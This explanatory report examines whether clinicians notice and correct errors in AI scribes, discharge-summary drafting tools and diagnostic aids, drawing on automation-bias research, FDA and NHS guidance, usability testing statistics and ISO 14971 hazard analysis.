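# Testing before deployment whether clinicians notice and correct the errors of clinical AI tools

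## How an AI error reaches a patient, and why the clinician's check matters

Clinical AI tools produce text, advice or measurements for use in a patient's care. Hospitals and general practices use them to write up consultations, summarise incoming letters, read scans and suggest diagnoses. The tools make mistakes, and the usual argument for their safety is that a clinician reads the output and corrects any errors before filing it or acting on it. Before a tool is deployed, testers can check whether clinicians do this by watching the intended users work on realistic outputs, some of them wrong.

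### Drafting tools and advice tools

A drafting tool writes a note, summary, letter or message for a clinician to check and sign. A familiar example is the AI scribe, which records and transcribes a consultation, then turns the transcript into a note for the patient's record. England's National Health Service (NHS) uses 27 different scribes, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. An advice tool suggests a diagnosis, a reading of an image or a treatment. The simulation study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested one that shows a doctor possible diagnoses while the patient is still in the room.

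Clinicians have to check the two kinds of tool differently. A doctor given a suggested diagnosis can, at least in principle, examine the patient, reach an independent diagnosis and compare the two. To check a draft, the clinician has to compare it with its sources, which may be a conversation that ended ten minutes ago or a long hospital record. Some errors in drafts are fabrications, content that the source does not support (many papers call these hallucinations). Others are omissions, where the draft leaves out something clinically important and no wrong text is there to arouse suspicion. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a study of clinicians' accounts, includes one from a rehabilitation clinician who received an AI-written discharge summary from another hospital. The summary read well and listed the drugs, but it gave no reason for the dose of an anticonvulsant,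 and the clinician could not tell from it whether the patient had ever had a seizure.

A hypothetical hospital wants to buy an AI tool that drafts discharge summaries. When a patient is ready to go home, the tool retrieves the ward notes, test results and medication chart from the electronic record and drafts a summary: why the patient came in, what the staff found and did, which medicines the patient now takes, and what the general practitioner (GP) should do next. A junior doctor opens the draft, edits it and signs it. The summary then goes to the GP and the patient.

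### From error to harm

Suppose an elderly patient's medication chart lists bisoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, at 2.5 mg once a day. Harm from a wrong dose would happen in five steps.

1. The tool errs: the draft gives the dose as 25 mg.
2. The error reaches the user. No automatic filter stops it, and the doctor has the draft on the screen with the wrong dose in it.
3. The doctor notices that the dose is wrong, or does not. Noticing is detection.
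4. The doctor corrects the error properly, or does not. Correction means changing, rejecting or escalating the output so that it can no longer cause the harm.
5. The patient comes to harm, or does not. A missed error, one that survives the doctor's check, may still meet a pharmacist who queries it or a patient who wonders why the tablets look different.

A doctor can notice an error (step 3) and still fail to correct it (step 4). Say the doctor sees 25 mg and senses that it is far too much. With four more summaries to finish, the doctor types 10 mg, a common dose on the ward, without opening the medication chart. The doctor has detected the error, but the patient goes home on four times the right dose. In one respect the new mistake is worse than the old one, because a pharmacist would very probably stop 25 mg, which is above the normal maximum, while 10 mg is an ordinary dose that nobody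 later in the process would have reason to question. A tester who recorded only whether the doctor reacted to the dose would count this as a success.

Something similar has happened in practice. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports the case of a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to diabetic eye screening. His GP practice used Annie, a tool from Anima Health, to summarise incoming documents. Around the time he went to hospital with tonsillitis, an Annie summary was added to his record that described chest pain, likely angina and type 2 diabetes, and gave the source as a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". An NHS representative said that a medical summariser, a member of staff who condenses such documents for the record, had noticed the mistake and begun to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. A nurse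 later questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test. The NHS representative called the episode a one-off human error, but another NHS worker told Nolan that such errors are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces summaries as wrong as that one.

With advice tools, the last step is often a treatment. The review article *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. The gap between those two figures arises at step 5, because some accepted errors did not lead to such treatment.

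*Beyond Time Saved* points out that later clinicians make decisions from the record, so an error in a document has more time to do damage. Sometimes the patient stops it. The Next Web describes a case from Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, in which doctors told a patient they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, after a scribe dropped "null" from the result "null demyelination". Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports several stories of patients who noticed errors that a professional had missed. These came from a self-selecting survey that drew 44 accounts, so they can't be used to estimate a rate. Healthwatch England also considers it unclear whether scribes' summaries contain more or fewer inaccuracies than those clinicians write themselves.

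### Automation bias

Why would a trained doctor read past a tenfold overdose? Tiredness and haste explain some of it. Researchers who study how people work with machines describe a further cause, automation bias: the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to stop looking for problems, when other evidence should prompt doubt. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues gave the standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, quotes. In their words people use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Two sorts of mistake follow. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. In an omission error, the person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. (The omission here is the person's lapse, which is a different thing from a gap in a draft.)

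The idea comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who worked without it did better. The abstract already listed intensive care units, along with nuclear power plants and aircraft, as places where such aids were spreading.

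A second experiment, with professional pilots, bears more directly on the clinician's check. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, varied how accountable pilots were for their performance and found that this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only when they went back through the data. Pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signals that had never appeared. If doctors resemble pilots in these respects, a hospital gains little by reminding them that they are responsible for the note, and what they say afterwards is weak evidence of whether they checked it.

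Medical researchers began studying automation bias as computers entered clinical work. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) examined it in the software that doctors use to order drugs. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a related tendency called automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely as it becomes more reliable. A better tool may therefore produce fewer errors while its users catch a smaller share of them. AHRQ also notes that hospitals often adopt AI to reduce workload, and that clinicians may get that benefit by reviewing less carefully. Fluent AI-written text may strengthen the bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but found no study that had tested it directly.

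### What official guidance asks of the clinician

AHRQ describes the clinician as the "final filter" for both AI advice and AI drafts, and warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. Official bodies still rely on that review. NHS North East London's *AI Scribe Patient Info Leaflet* (2025) promises patients that "your clinician will review and edit all the notes" before they enter the record. In a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults for Healthwatch England, 69% said they would be more comfortable with an AI scribe if the professional clearly committed to checking its work. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital boards dated 29 July 2026, states that users remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving what these tools generate before anyone relies on it for care. The letter also lists automation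 bias among the risks for boards to consider.

American law applies a similar idea to advice tools. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. One condition, described in the law firm Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, is that the software should let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation rather than rely primarily on it. But the FDA thinks software for time-critical decisions might not allow such a review, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

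*Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) reviewed 74 English-language documents from regulators, government bodies and health-system organisations. Thirteen dealt directly with AI scribes or AI-written records, and the other 61 covered related matters such as privacy and device law. In the 13, the clinician's check is the central safeguard and the clearest point of agreement, but the documents differ on what the check is. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health asks the clinician to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete", which makes the check an act of authorship. Ontario's privacy commissioner wants the software to flag unreviewed text and withhold it from disclosure until someone has verified it. The issuing bodies also worry about different errors. Australia's safety commission warns of invented diagnoses and of "medication" turning into "mediation",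 while a Welsh health board warns of "does" becoming "does not".

Few of the 13 documents state how long a careful review should take. Atiku adds that professional bodies require clinicians to verify the draft but don't specify whether to compare it with memory, the transcript, the audio, the structured fields of the record or the patient's own account. This ambiguity is the main problem for the bisoprolol dose, since a doctor who checks against memory and one who opens the medication chart have both "reviewed" the summary.

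Atiku uses the term "drafting fiction" for the convention that AI text stays provisional until a clinician authenticates it. The term does not allege bad faith, since lawyers use such fictions to settle who is responsible for what. Atiku considers this one credible only where clinicians have the time and the interface to review the text, and where there is evidence that they did. Errors are common enough for these conditions to matter. Testers at an NHS digital centre in south-west England, whose report is among the 13, found mistakes in summaries from every AI scribe they tried, and found that accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software.

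Atiku coded the documents alone. The paper studied guidance, not clinicians, so it cannot show how well clinicians check. The search closed on 10 May 2026, before the July letter to hospital boards, which also sets a duty to review without giving a method for doing it.

### Who assesses a tool before deployment

In England, the supplier and the hospital assess the product's safety, and the regulator is involved only for some products. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* sets out this division. The supplier assesses its product under DCB0129, a clinical safety standard. The hospital appoints a Clinical Safety Officer and makes its own assessment under a companion standard, DCB0160. That standard requires a hazard log, a monitoring plan and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use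 in a stated setting. NHS safety requirements apply to digital products whether or not they count as medical devices. NHS England also keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Great Britain, and its device rules apply only to products with a medical purpose. The invented hospital's tool almost exactly matches a worked example in the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), which describes software that drafts a discharge summary from the patient record for a clinician to review and edit. The MHRA does not class this software as a medical device, provided that the manufacturer does not intend it to derive or recommend anything new. If the supplier added a feature that suggests diagnoses,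 the product would become a device, even with a disclaimer on the screen. Devices in Class IIa and above also need certification from an approved outside body. Annie, the tool in the diabetes case, was registered in Class I, the lowest class. The boundary between devices and other software is contested, and the Royal College of Physicians (RCP) is concerned about how much it leaves to individual clinicians and hospitals. It may also change, as the government has yet to respond to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026).

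For now, no device regulator will examine the discharge-summary tool before the hospital starts using it. NHS England advises hospitals to ask the supplier for evidence of accuracy, including the rate of errors and omissions in the tool's drafts. But the supplier cannot work out from the drafts alone how many wrong doses the hospital's doctors would miss, because that also depends on the doctors, how easily they can reach the medication chart from the draft, and how many summaries are waiting at the end of a shift.

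## What usability testing shows, and why a pass does not establish safety

If the hospital asks its supplier how well doctors can use the discharge-summary tool, the supplier may send a usability test report. In a usability test, intended users carry out tasks with the product while testers watch for hesitation, confusion and mistakes. This is a good way to find faults in screens, buttons and instructions, but it does not show whether a doctor would notice a wrong dose in a fluent, well-laid-out summary. A tool can earn excellent ratings from people who miss most of its errors, as happened in a simulation with 20 American physicians.

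### How testers run a usability test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the method at length in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The agency uses "human factors engineering" and "usability engineering" interchangeably to mean applying knowledge of people's abilities and limits to design. It reissued the document in August 2026. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the update aligned the vocabulary with current standards but did not change the agency's expectations for testing.

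The international counterpart is the standard IEC 62366-1. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, notes that the FDA describes specific activities and methods, whereas the standard describes the process. The MHRA does not class the hospital supplier's tool as a medical device, so neither document binds the supplier, but the hospital can still use the methods.

During development, testers run formative tests to find design weaknesses that can still be fixed. In a cognitive walk-through, a tester guides the participant through the product and asks them to think aloud. In a simulated-use test, the participant works more independently on a realistic task, with a manikin or an invented record in place of a patient. The groups can be small. The handbook chapter *What is an appropriate sample size?* cites a well-known study suggesting that five sessions will produce many of the findings of a much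 larger study. Five junior doctors might be enough to reveal that people overlook the medication list in a draft summary because they have to scroll down to see it. The FDA warns against using formative results to judge how often a problem occurs, since the participants may be unusually well trained, capable or careful.

Once the design is final, testers run a summative test, which the FDA calls human factors validation testing. This test, which a product passes or fails, should show that the intended users can work with the product under realistic conditions without serious mistakes. The FDA wants at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so a tool that junior doctors and ward pharmacists use in different ways would need at least 30. Regulators that rely on IEC 62366 set no minimum, according to the handbook.

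Several of the FDA's rules for summative tests exist to keep behaviour natural. The manufacturer's employees should not take part. Participants get the same training as real users, then wait an hour or some days before the test so that it allows for forgetting. They do not think aloud, because people don't normally do that at work. Testers decide beforehand what counts as success on each task, and they judge it by watching participants rather than relying only on their opinions. They then interview participants about every mistake and near miss, although the FDA points out that users sometimes don't notice their own errors or can't explain them.

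The summative test has to cover every critical task, meaning any task that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. Testers look for use errors. Under the FDA's 2016 definition, a use error has four elements:

- the user does something, or fails to do something, contrary to what the manufacturer expected;
- the result differs from what the user expected;
- a failure of the device is not the only cause;
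- harm follows, or could have followed.

In one of the FDA's invented examples, users type a patient's weight in pounds into a device that accepts only kilograms, without realizing their mistake. The suggested fix is to make the unit more noticeable on the screen. Usability testing works best on faults like this one, which an observer can see and trace to the design.

### Satisfaction and workload scores

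Reports of usability tests often also include questionnaire scores. On the System Usability Scale, a common questionnaire, participants rate their agreement with ten statements, such as "the system is easy to use", from 1 to 5. To get a score from 0 to 100, the scorer subtracts 1 from the rating of each favourable statement, subtracts the rating of each unfavourable statement from 5, and multiplies the sum of the results by 2.5. The NASA Task Load Index measures workload. Participants rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did.

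None of the ten statements in the usability scale is about whether the system's output was correct. One is about whether the user felt confident, so a doctor who signs a wrong summary without suspecting anything raises the score. A low workload score is also ambiguous, because the tool may have made checking easier or the doctor may have done less of it.

### What the FDA asks manufacturers to submit

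In late May 2026 the FDA issued a second guidance, on how much of this work a manufacturer should show when it applies to sell a device. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, notes that companies had not always known which types of device needed human factors testing. The uncertainty was greatest for the 510(k) route, by which the FDA clears devices substantially equivalent to ones already on sale. FDA staff explained the guidance in a July webcast, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), and the guidance has applied since 1 August.

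The manufacturer works through a flowchart. It asks whether the product modifies an existing device and, if so, whether the change affects the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling. It then asks whether the product involves critical tasks, or whether the change adds or affects any. If it does, the manufacturer considers how complex the interface is, what its record in use has been and how good the existing safeguards are, and decides whether to submit new test results. The outcome is one of three categories:

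| Category | What the manufacturer submits |
|---|---|
| 1 | A conclusion and a short summary |
| 2 | A reasoned case for leaving out new validation testing |
| 3 | A full report, with an analysis of what could go wrong in each user task and the results of a summative test |

These categories determine only what companies submit to the FDA. The agency's staff stressed that companies should consider human factors during development whether or not they submit test results.

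In one of the FDA's worked examples, a company improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut but leaves the screen unchanged. The FDA places this change in Category 1, so a short statement is enough for the human factors part of the application. That is sensible if the concern is buttons and labels, but the new algorithm may overlook different lesions and raise different false alarms, and its users learned what to watch for from the old one. The FDA can examine the algorithm's accuracy elsewhere in the application, but the human factors part need not include evidence that doctors catch the new version's mistakes.

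The FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, treats the interface as a possible safeguard against users lacking or misunderstanding information they need to use a device safely. It recommends that the labelling explain what the model's output means, how to use it, how well the model performs in different groups of patients and what its known limitations are. For instance, when a model suggests a rare form of a disease, users may benefit from knowing that the training data included only a few patients with that form.

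Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, highlights a sentence in the draft about the "distinct information comprehension risks" that AI devices may introduce. Henry and Forton (2026), writing for Emergo by UL, consider the draft's advice on human factors fairly extensive. But comprehension is only part of the problem, because a doctor can understand "bisoprolol 25 mg" perfectly and still not notice that it is wrong.

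The draft is still not final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA has made finishing it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year. The agency also plans a first draft of guidance on generative AI, the kind that writes text. In August it published a discussion paper on the subject and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

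### Twenty physicians and eighteen draft replies

Clinicians already use generative AI outside those rules. More than 100 American health systems use it to help with messages that patients send through online portals, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues studied what happens when an AI-drafted reply is wrong.

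PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports a study of 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. The physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, edited the replies as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. One had a typing error in the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The researchers then checked whether each error remained in the reply the physician sent.

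For each of the four wrong drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, and seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent the draft unedited. On average, a physician missed the errors in two thirds of these drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Five flagged the problem in the reply about the sick child.

For each of the four drafts, at least 13 physicians missed the error and at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four edited the text but left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as evidence of checking would have credited those physicians with a proper review.

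Afterward, 19 of the 20 physicians said the drafts were helpful, 18 trusted them, 16 agreed that they reduced mental workload, 15 considered them safe to use, and 14 considered them accurate. Only one physician had corrected every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent a reply containing an error.

The physicians may have answered the survey carefully and sincerely. People judge a tool by the errors they notice, and a physician who noticed none of the four errors would have thought all 18 drafts were good. A high rating can therefore come from a tool that makes few errors or from users who miss them, and a tester can't tell which from the rating alone. The researchers suggest that the good drafts may have lowered the physicians' vigilance. They also mention mental fatigue and the tendency to assume that the AI's answer matches one's own.

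The study was small, took place in one region and used only four errors, so the two-thirds figure can't be assumed to hold for other tools. All the physicians worked with drafts, so nobody knows how many would have missed the clot or the ketoacidosis when writing the reply unaided. The gap between the physicians' opinions and their performance is harder to explain away, because both came from the same people and concerned the same drafts.

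Researchers often collect only clinicians' opinions. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals evaluated replies to patients, half of them written by an AI model and half by doctors. The AI replies scored higher for empathy and readability, with no significant difference in accuracy. Such a study can show which replies clinicians prefer, but it doesn't measure which errors they would miss when busy.

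### Why a pass leaves the question open

Suppose that in the supplier's summative test of the discharge-summary tool, fifteen junior doctors each reviewed and signed four drafts, the testers recorded no use errors, and the average usability score was high. How much would the hospital then know about whether doctors would notice and correct the wrong bisoprolol dose?

A usability test may not show whether doctors catch the tool's errors, because the tool is usually right. Suppose 15 doctors review 60 drafts in total, and one draft in 50 contains a serious error. The test would then include 1.2 such errors on average, with a 30% chance (0.98^60) of including none. Most likely, one or two of the doctors would see a draft with a serious error, and the others' smooth performance would only show how they handle correct drafts. If the supplier chose the cases because the tool handles them well,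 there may have been no errors to find.

Even when a draft used in testing contains an error, the testers may not record a use error if the doctor misses it. For example, a doctor might open the summary with bisoprolol at 25 mg, scroll through it, sign it and send it without difficulty. Under the FDA's definition, this is a use error only if the doctor departed from what the manufacturer expected. The doctor has failed if the test plan includes the task "find and correct wrong doses", but appears to have completed the task if the plan says "review the draft and sign it". In the second case, the wrong dose looks like a software failure and is left to the people who measure the tool's accuracy. They count the errors in drafts and have no reason to ask how many a doctor would catch.

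For a drafting tool, a manufacturer would have a weak case for excluding signing without reading from the results as misuse. The FDA does exclude "abnormal use", which the August 2026 version, as Research Collective describes it, defines as a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer cannot reasonably control any further through the interface. But manufacturers have good reason to expect skimming, given the research on automation bias, and a screen that showed the medication chart beside the draft would make a proper check easier.

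A test with only 15 participants can also miss a design fault. If the fault affects 5% of users, the chance that it affects none of the participants is 0.95^15, or about 46%.

The calculation can also start from the result. When nobody in a test fails, how high could the true failure rate still be? By the usual convention, the upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. If *p* is the failure rate and *n* the number of participants, that means solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives

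*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If all 15 doctors in a test corrected a wrong dose, the upper limit on the true miss rate would still be 18%. The formula for this limit assumes that the participants are typical of the tool's users and that their results are independent.

| Participants | Chance of seeing a problem that affects 5% of users | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures (95% confidence) |
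|---|---|---|
| 15 | 54% | 18% |
| 30 | 79% | 9.5% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 299 | almost 100% | 1% |

The FDA supports its minimum of 15 participants by citing an experiment by Faulkner (2003), who had 60 people use a piece of software and then compared how many problems samples of different sizes would have found. Samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average and always at least 90%. Samples of five found 86% on average, but the worst found only 55%. These results are what one would expect if most of the problems were common, since a problem that affects one user in five has a 96% chance of appearing among 15 people. The FDA doubts that anyone could calculate a statistically correct sample size for a given device, because users differ so much in how likely they are to run into a problem. It presents 15 as a practical minimum for finding design flaws and says the test is not meant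 to measure how often an error happens.

A small sample is still enough to expose a bad failure, provided the test includes wrong outputs. If 65% of doctors miss an error, as in the Biro simulation, the chance that all 15 doctors in a test will catch it is about one in seven million.

### Wrong outputs as critical tasks

A usability specialist could reply that all this describes a badly planned test. The method allows testers to include wrong outputs, and the FDA's own rules seem to call for it. Checking the medication list in a discharge summary is a critical task because doing it badly could cause serious harm, and participants must perform every critical task. Nobody can correct a wrong dose in a draft where all the doses are right, so testers have to include an inserted error, meaning one they put into the output on purpose.

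Testers already do something similar with other devices. One of the FDA's examples is whether nurses respond to an alarm in the next room, and testers have to set off the alarm to find out. The FDA also considers it important to test rare situations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. IEC 62366-1 allows the same approach. Its nearest equivalent to a critical task is the "hazard-related use scenario", a sequence of use that could end in harm, and a doctor signing off a wrong dose clearly fits that description.

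Researchers have begun to write guidance specifically for AI. *Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mathias, Schmitt and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) analyses the risks that arise when people work with AI devices and makes recommendations to manufacturers and those who evaluate their products, according to an article from the institute behind the work (EKFZ for Digital Health, *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices*). The institute's university, TU Dresden (2026), adds that regulators should in the long term consider human factors systematically when they evaluate AI-based health technologies.

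For the discharge-summary tool, the testers could change 2.5 mg to 25 mg in one of the drafts and decide before the test that a doctor passes only if the signed summary gives the dose on the medication chart. A doctor who changes 25 mg to 10 mg from memory would fail. If several doctors fail, the FDA does not accept extra training or rewritten instructions as a fix unless the manufacturer provides new data showing that they work.

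This reply answers much of the objection, but only if a hazard analysis has listed the check as a critical task and identified which wrong outputs could cause serious harm. It also doesn't tell the hospital how likely a use error is. The FDA focuses on how severe the harm could be, because the probability of a use error is so hard to estimate, and it sets no numerical pass mark. It allows some use errors to remain after the test if no design change would reduce them further and the benefits outweigh the risk. Its example is a blood glucose meter whose users have read the warning but skip the disinfectant wipe because "that's just not how I do it".

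Before relying on doctors to correct AI-drafted summaries, a hospital would want to know how often they miss an error. Suppose it sends out 300 summaries a week, and one draft in 100 contains a serious dose error. If doctors miss two thirds of these errors, two wrong doses leave the hospital every week. If they miss 5%, about one does every seven weeks. A test in which all 15 doctors catch the error rules out a miss rate of two thirds, but it can't distinguish 5% from 18%, which would mean about one wrong dose every two weeks.

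### What usability testing is still good for

Doctors cannot correct an error if the software gets in their way, and usability testing is the best way to find out whether it does. In the Annie case, the distracted staff member saved the uncorrected summary by mistake. A test with a staged interruption might well have shown that the software made this easy. The FDA gives a comparable example, in which an interrupted user leaves some data fields blank without realising it, and suggests an alert.

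Having few participants is not a serious limitation in usability testing, because testers want to know why errors happen, and a few interviews can reveal the cause. In another of the FDA's invented examples, three participants start to purge an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. The observers cannot tell why, but in interviews the three explain that the purge options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no mistake say the same. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, tests it again and sees no errors on that task.

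For the discharge-summary tool, formative tests could show whether doctors can find the medication chart from the draft, how many clicks it takes and whether they lose their place when they return to the draft. They could also compare a layout that puts the chart beside the draft with one that hides it behind a tab. It makes sense to run these tests before any test of error detection, because otherwise the testers will struggle to tell whether a doctor who missed the wrong dose chose not to look at the chart or gave up trying to open it.

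## Listing the hazards and the controls that are meant to contain them

A hospital can't test every mistake that a discharge-summary tool might make, so before designing a test, it has to list the mistakes that could hurt a patient and what is supposed to stop each one. Safety engineers call this hazard analysis, and they use "control" to mean a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. For a drafting tool, one control is almost always "the clinician reviews the draft".

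### Hazard, hazardous situation and harm

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The current edition (ISO, 2019), which ISO confirmed in March 2025, covers software that is itself a medical device. The hospital's tool is not a medical device, but the standard's vocabulary fits the problem well.

For example, an elderly woman takes apixaban, an anticoagulant, because atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, makes blood clots more likely. She comes into hospital with pneumonia, and ward staff pause the apixaban for a procedure and then restart it. The tool's draft discharge summary leaves the drug out, and the doctor signs it. Her GP practice updates her repeat prescriptions to match the summary, so her tablets run out, and some weeks later she has a stroke.

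In the standard's terms, the stroke is the harm. The hazard, a potential source of harm, is the incomplete list of medicines. The hazardous situation, in which a person is exposed to the hazard, is the woman being at home without her anticoagulant. The standard's examples of hazards include electricity, heat and incorrect information. According to the Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation*, the last example often confuses manufacturers, because incorrect information cannot injure anyone directly. The incomplete list can cause harm only after somebody acts on it, so the doctor has a chance to correct it first.

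Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices* describes that probability as having two parts: the hazardous situation has to arise, and it then has to lead to harm. If *P*₁ is the probability that the situation arises and *P*₂ the probability that it then causes harm,

probability of harm = *P*₁ × *P*₂.

The doctor's check affects only *P*₁. Whether a patient without apixaban has a stroke depends on her heart and on how long she goes without the drug.

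Some invented numbers illustrate how much can depend on the doctors' check. The hospital sends out 300 summaries a week, or 15,600 a year. If one patient in ten takes an anticoagulant and the tool omits the drug from one in 100 of those patients' drafts, about 16 drafts a year will be faulty. Suppose also that GPs, pharmacists and patients catch half of the omissions that the doctors miss, and that one in 100 of the patients who go without the drug has a stroke as a result.

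| Share of omissions that doctors miss | Summaries sent without the drug, per year | Patients who go without it, per year | Average time between strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (nobody checks) | 15.6 | 7.8 | 13 years |
| Two thirds | 10.4 | 5.2 | 19 years |
| 5% | 0.8 | 0.4 | about 250 years |

The hospital could not tell which row of this table applies to it by counting strokes, because even in the worst case they would be years apart and someone would have to trace each one back to a missing line in a letter. If 100 similar hospitals used the tool, the supplier could expect about five strokes a year across them at a miss rate of two thirds, and about one every two or three years at a miss rate of 5%.

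### The order of preference among controls

ISO 14971 ranks controls, and manufacturers have to consider them in this order:

1. Make the design itself safe. The software could copy the medicines straight from the medication chart and leave the AI to write only the narrative.
2. Add a protective measure. The software could compare the draft with the chart and prevent the doctor from signing until each difference has an explanation.
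3. Give users safety information and, where appropriate, training. A notice could remind doctors to check the medicines.

The doctor's review most resembles the last group, because software can force a doctor to press "sign" but can't force anyone to notice that apixaban is missing. A supplier that relies on review alone is therefore using the kind of control that the standard ranks lowest, and it should be able to explain why it could not use a higher-ranked one.

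Manufacturers must also consider whether a control creates new risks. An alert for every difference between the draft and the chart would fire for each laxative and sleeping tablet the ward had deliberately stopped. Doctors might soon dismiss the alerts without reading them, including the one about apixaban.

As Emergo by UL explains, the standard then requires the manufacturer to verify separately that the control is present in the finished product and that it reduces the risk. A review screen with a "sign" button would meet the first requirement, but someone has to watch doctors use it to learn whether the review reduces the risk. Both ISO 14971 and the FDA's 2016 guidance accept that a human factors validation test can sometimes provide this evidence.

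Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. The manufacturer judges it against criteria set beforehand and, if it is too high, looks for further controls or, where none is practicable, asks whether the benefits outweigh it. Sometimes nobody can estimate the probability of harm, and the companion guidance, ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), covers such cases. An untested clinician review is arguably one of them, and a cautious team would assume that it does not reduce the risk until they had some evidence that it does.

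### What ISO/TS 24971-2 adds for machine learning

ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, June 2026) explains how to apply ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning, and adds no new process or requirements. NSF, a certification and consulting organisation, considers its table of hazards the most practically useful part. According to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the table's 15 rows trace hazards through sequences of events to harms and possible controls. The table includes overtrust, in which users rely on an output more than is justified.

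The final draft that the Slovenian standards body SIST (2026) circulated gives advice that also applies to tests of clinicians. It recommends that the risk management team include people trained in usability engineering, who understand how users might misinterpret the output, and people who know the clinical workflow. It also advises manufacturers to set their acceptance criteria for the device at the start of development, so that test results don't influence them. For example, a hospital that learns its doctors catch 80% of omissions before it has set a criterion will be tempted to decide that 80% is enough.

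NSF's main criticism is that the document explains what to worry about "but rarely how much or how to measure". A manufacturer could copy the hazard of overtrust from the document into its own analysis and still not know how often users overlook an error.

The document also excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. The scope of an earlier draft from ISO (2025) did not exclude them. NSF calls the boundary "conceptually leaky", because large language models are machine learning models, and manufacturers of hybrid products will have to decide whether the document covers them. The discharge-summary tool is out of scope both because it uses generative AI and because it is not a medical device. The supplier can use the idea of overtrust, but it has no ISO guidance written for its kind of product.

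### England's standards for suppliers and hospitals

The NHS introduced the suppliers' standard, DCB0129, and its companion for hospitals and other users, DCB0160, in 2009. The current versions date from 2018. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026), written for NHS England, compares them with the international standard. The DCB standards cover only harm to patients, whereas ISO 14971 also covers harm to users. The DCB standards apply to software devices that form part of a health IT system, but not to stand-alone software devices or the software inside a physical device such as an insulin pump. A manufacturer that has already followed ISO 14971 must still complete DCB0129 where it applies.

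Both standards require a Clinical Safety Officer, who must currently be a registered health or care professional. The officer reviews the risks, makes sure the organisation manages them before deployment, and signs off the system as safe to use.

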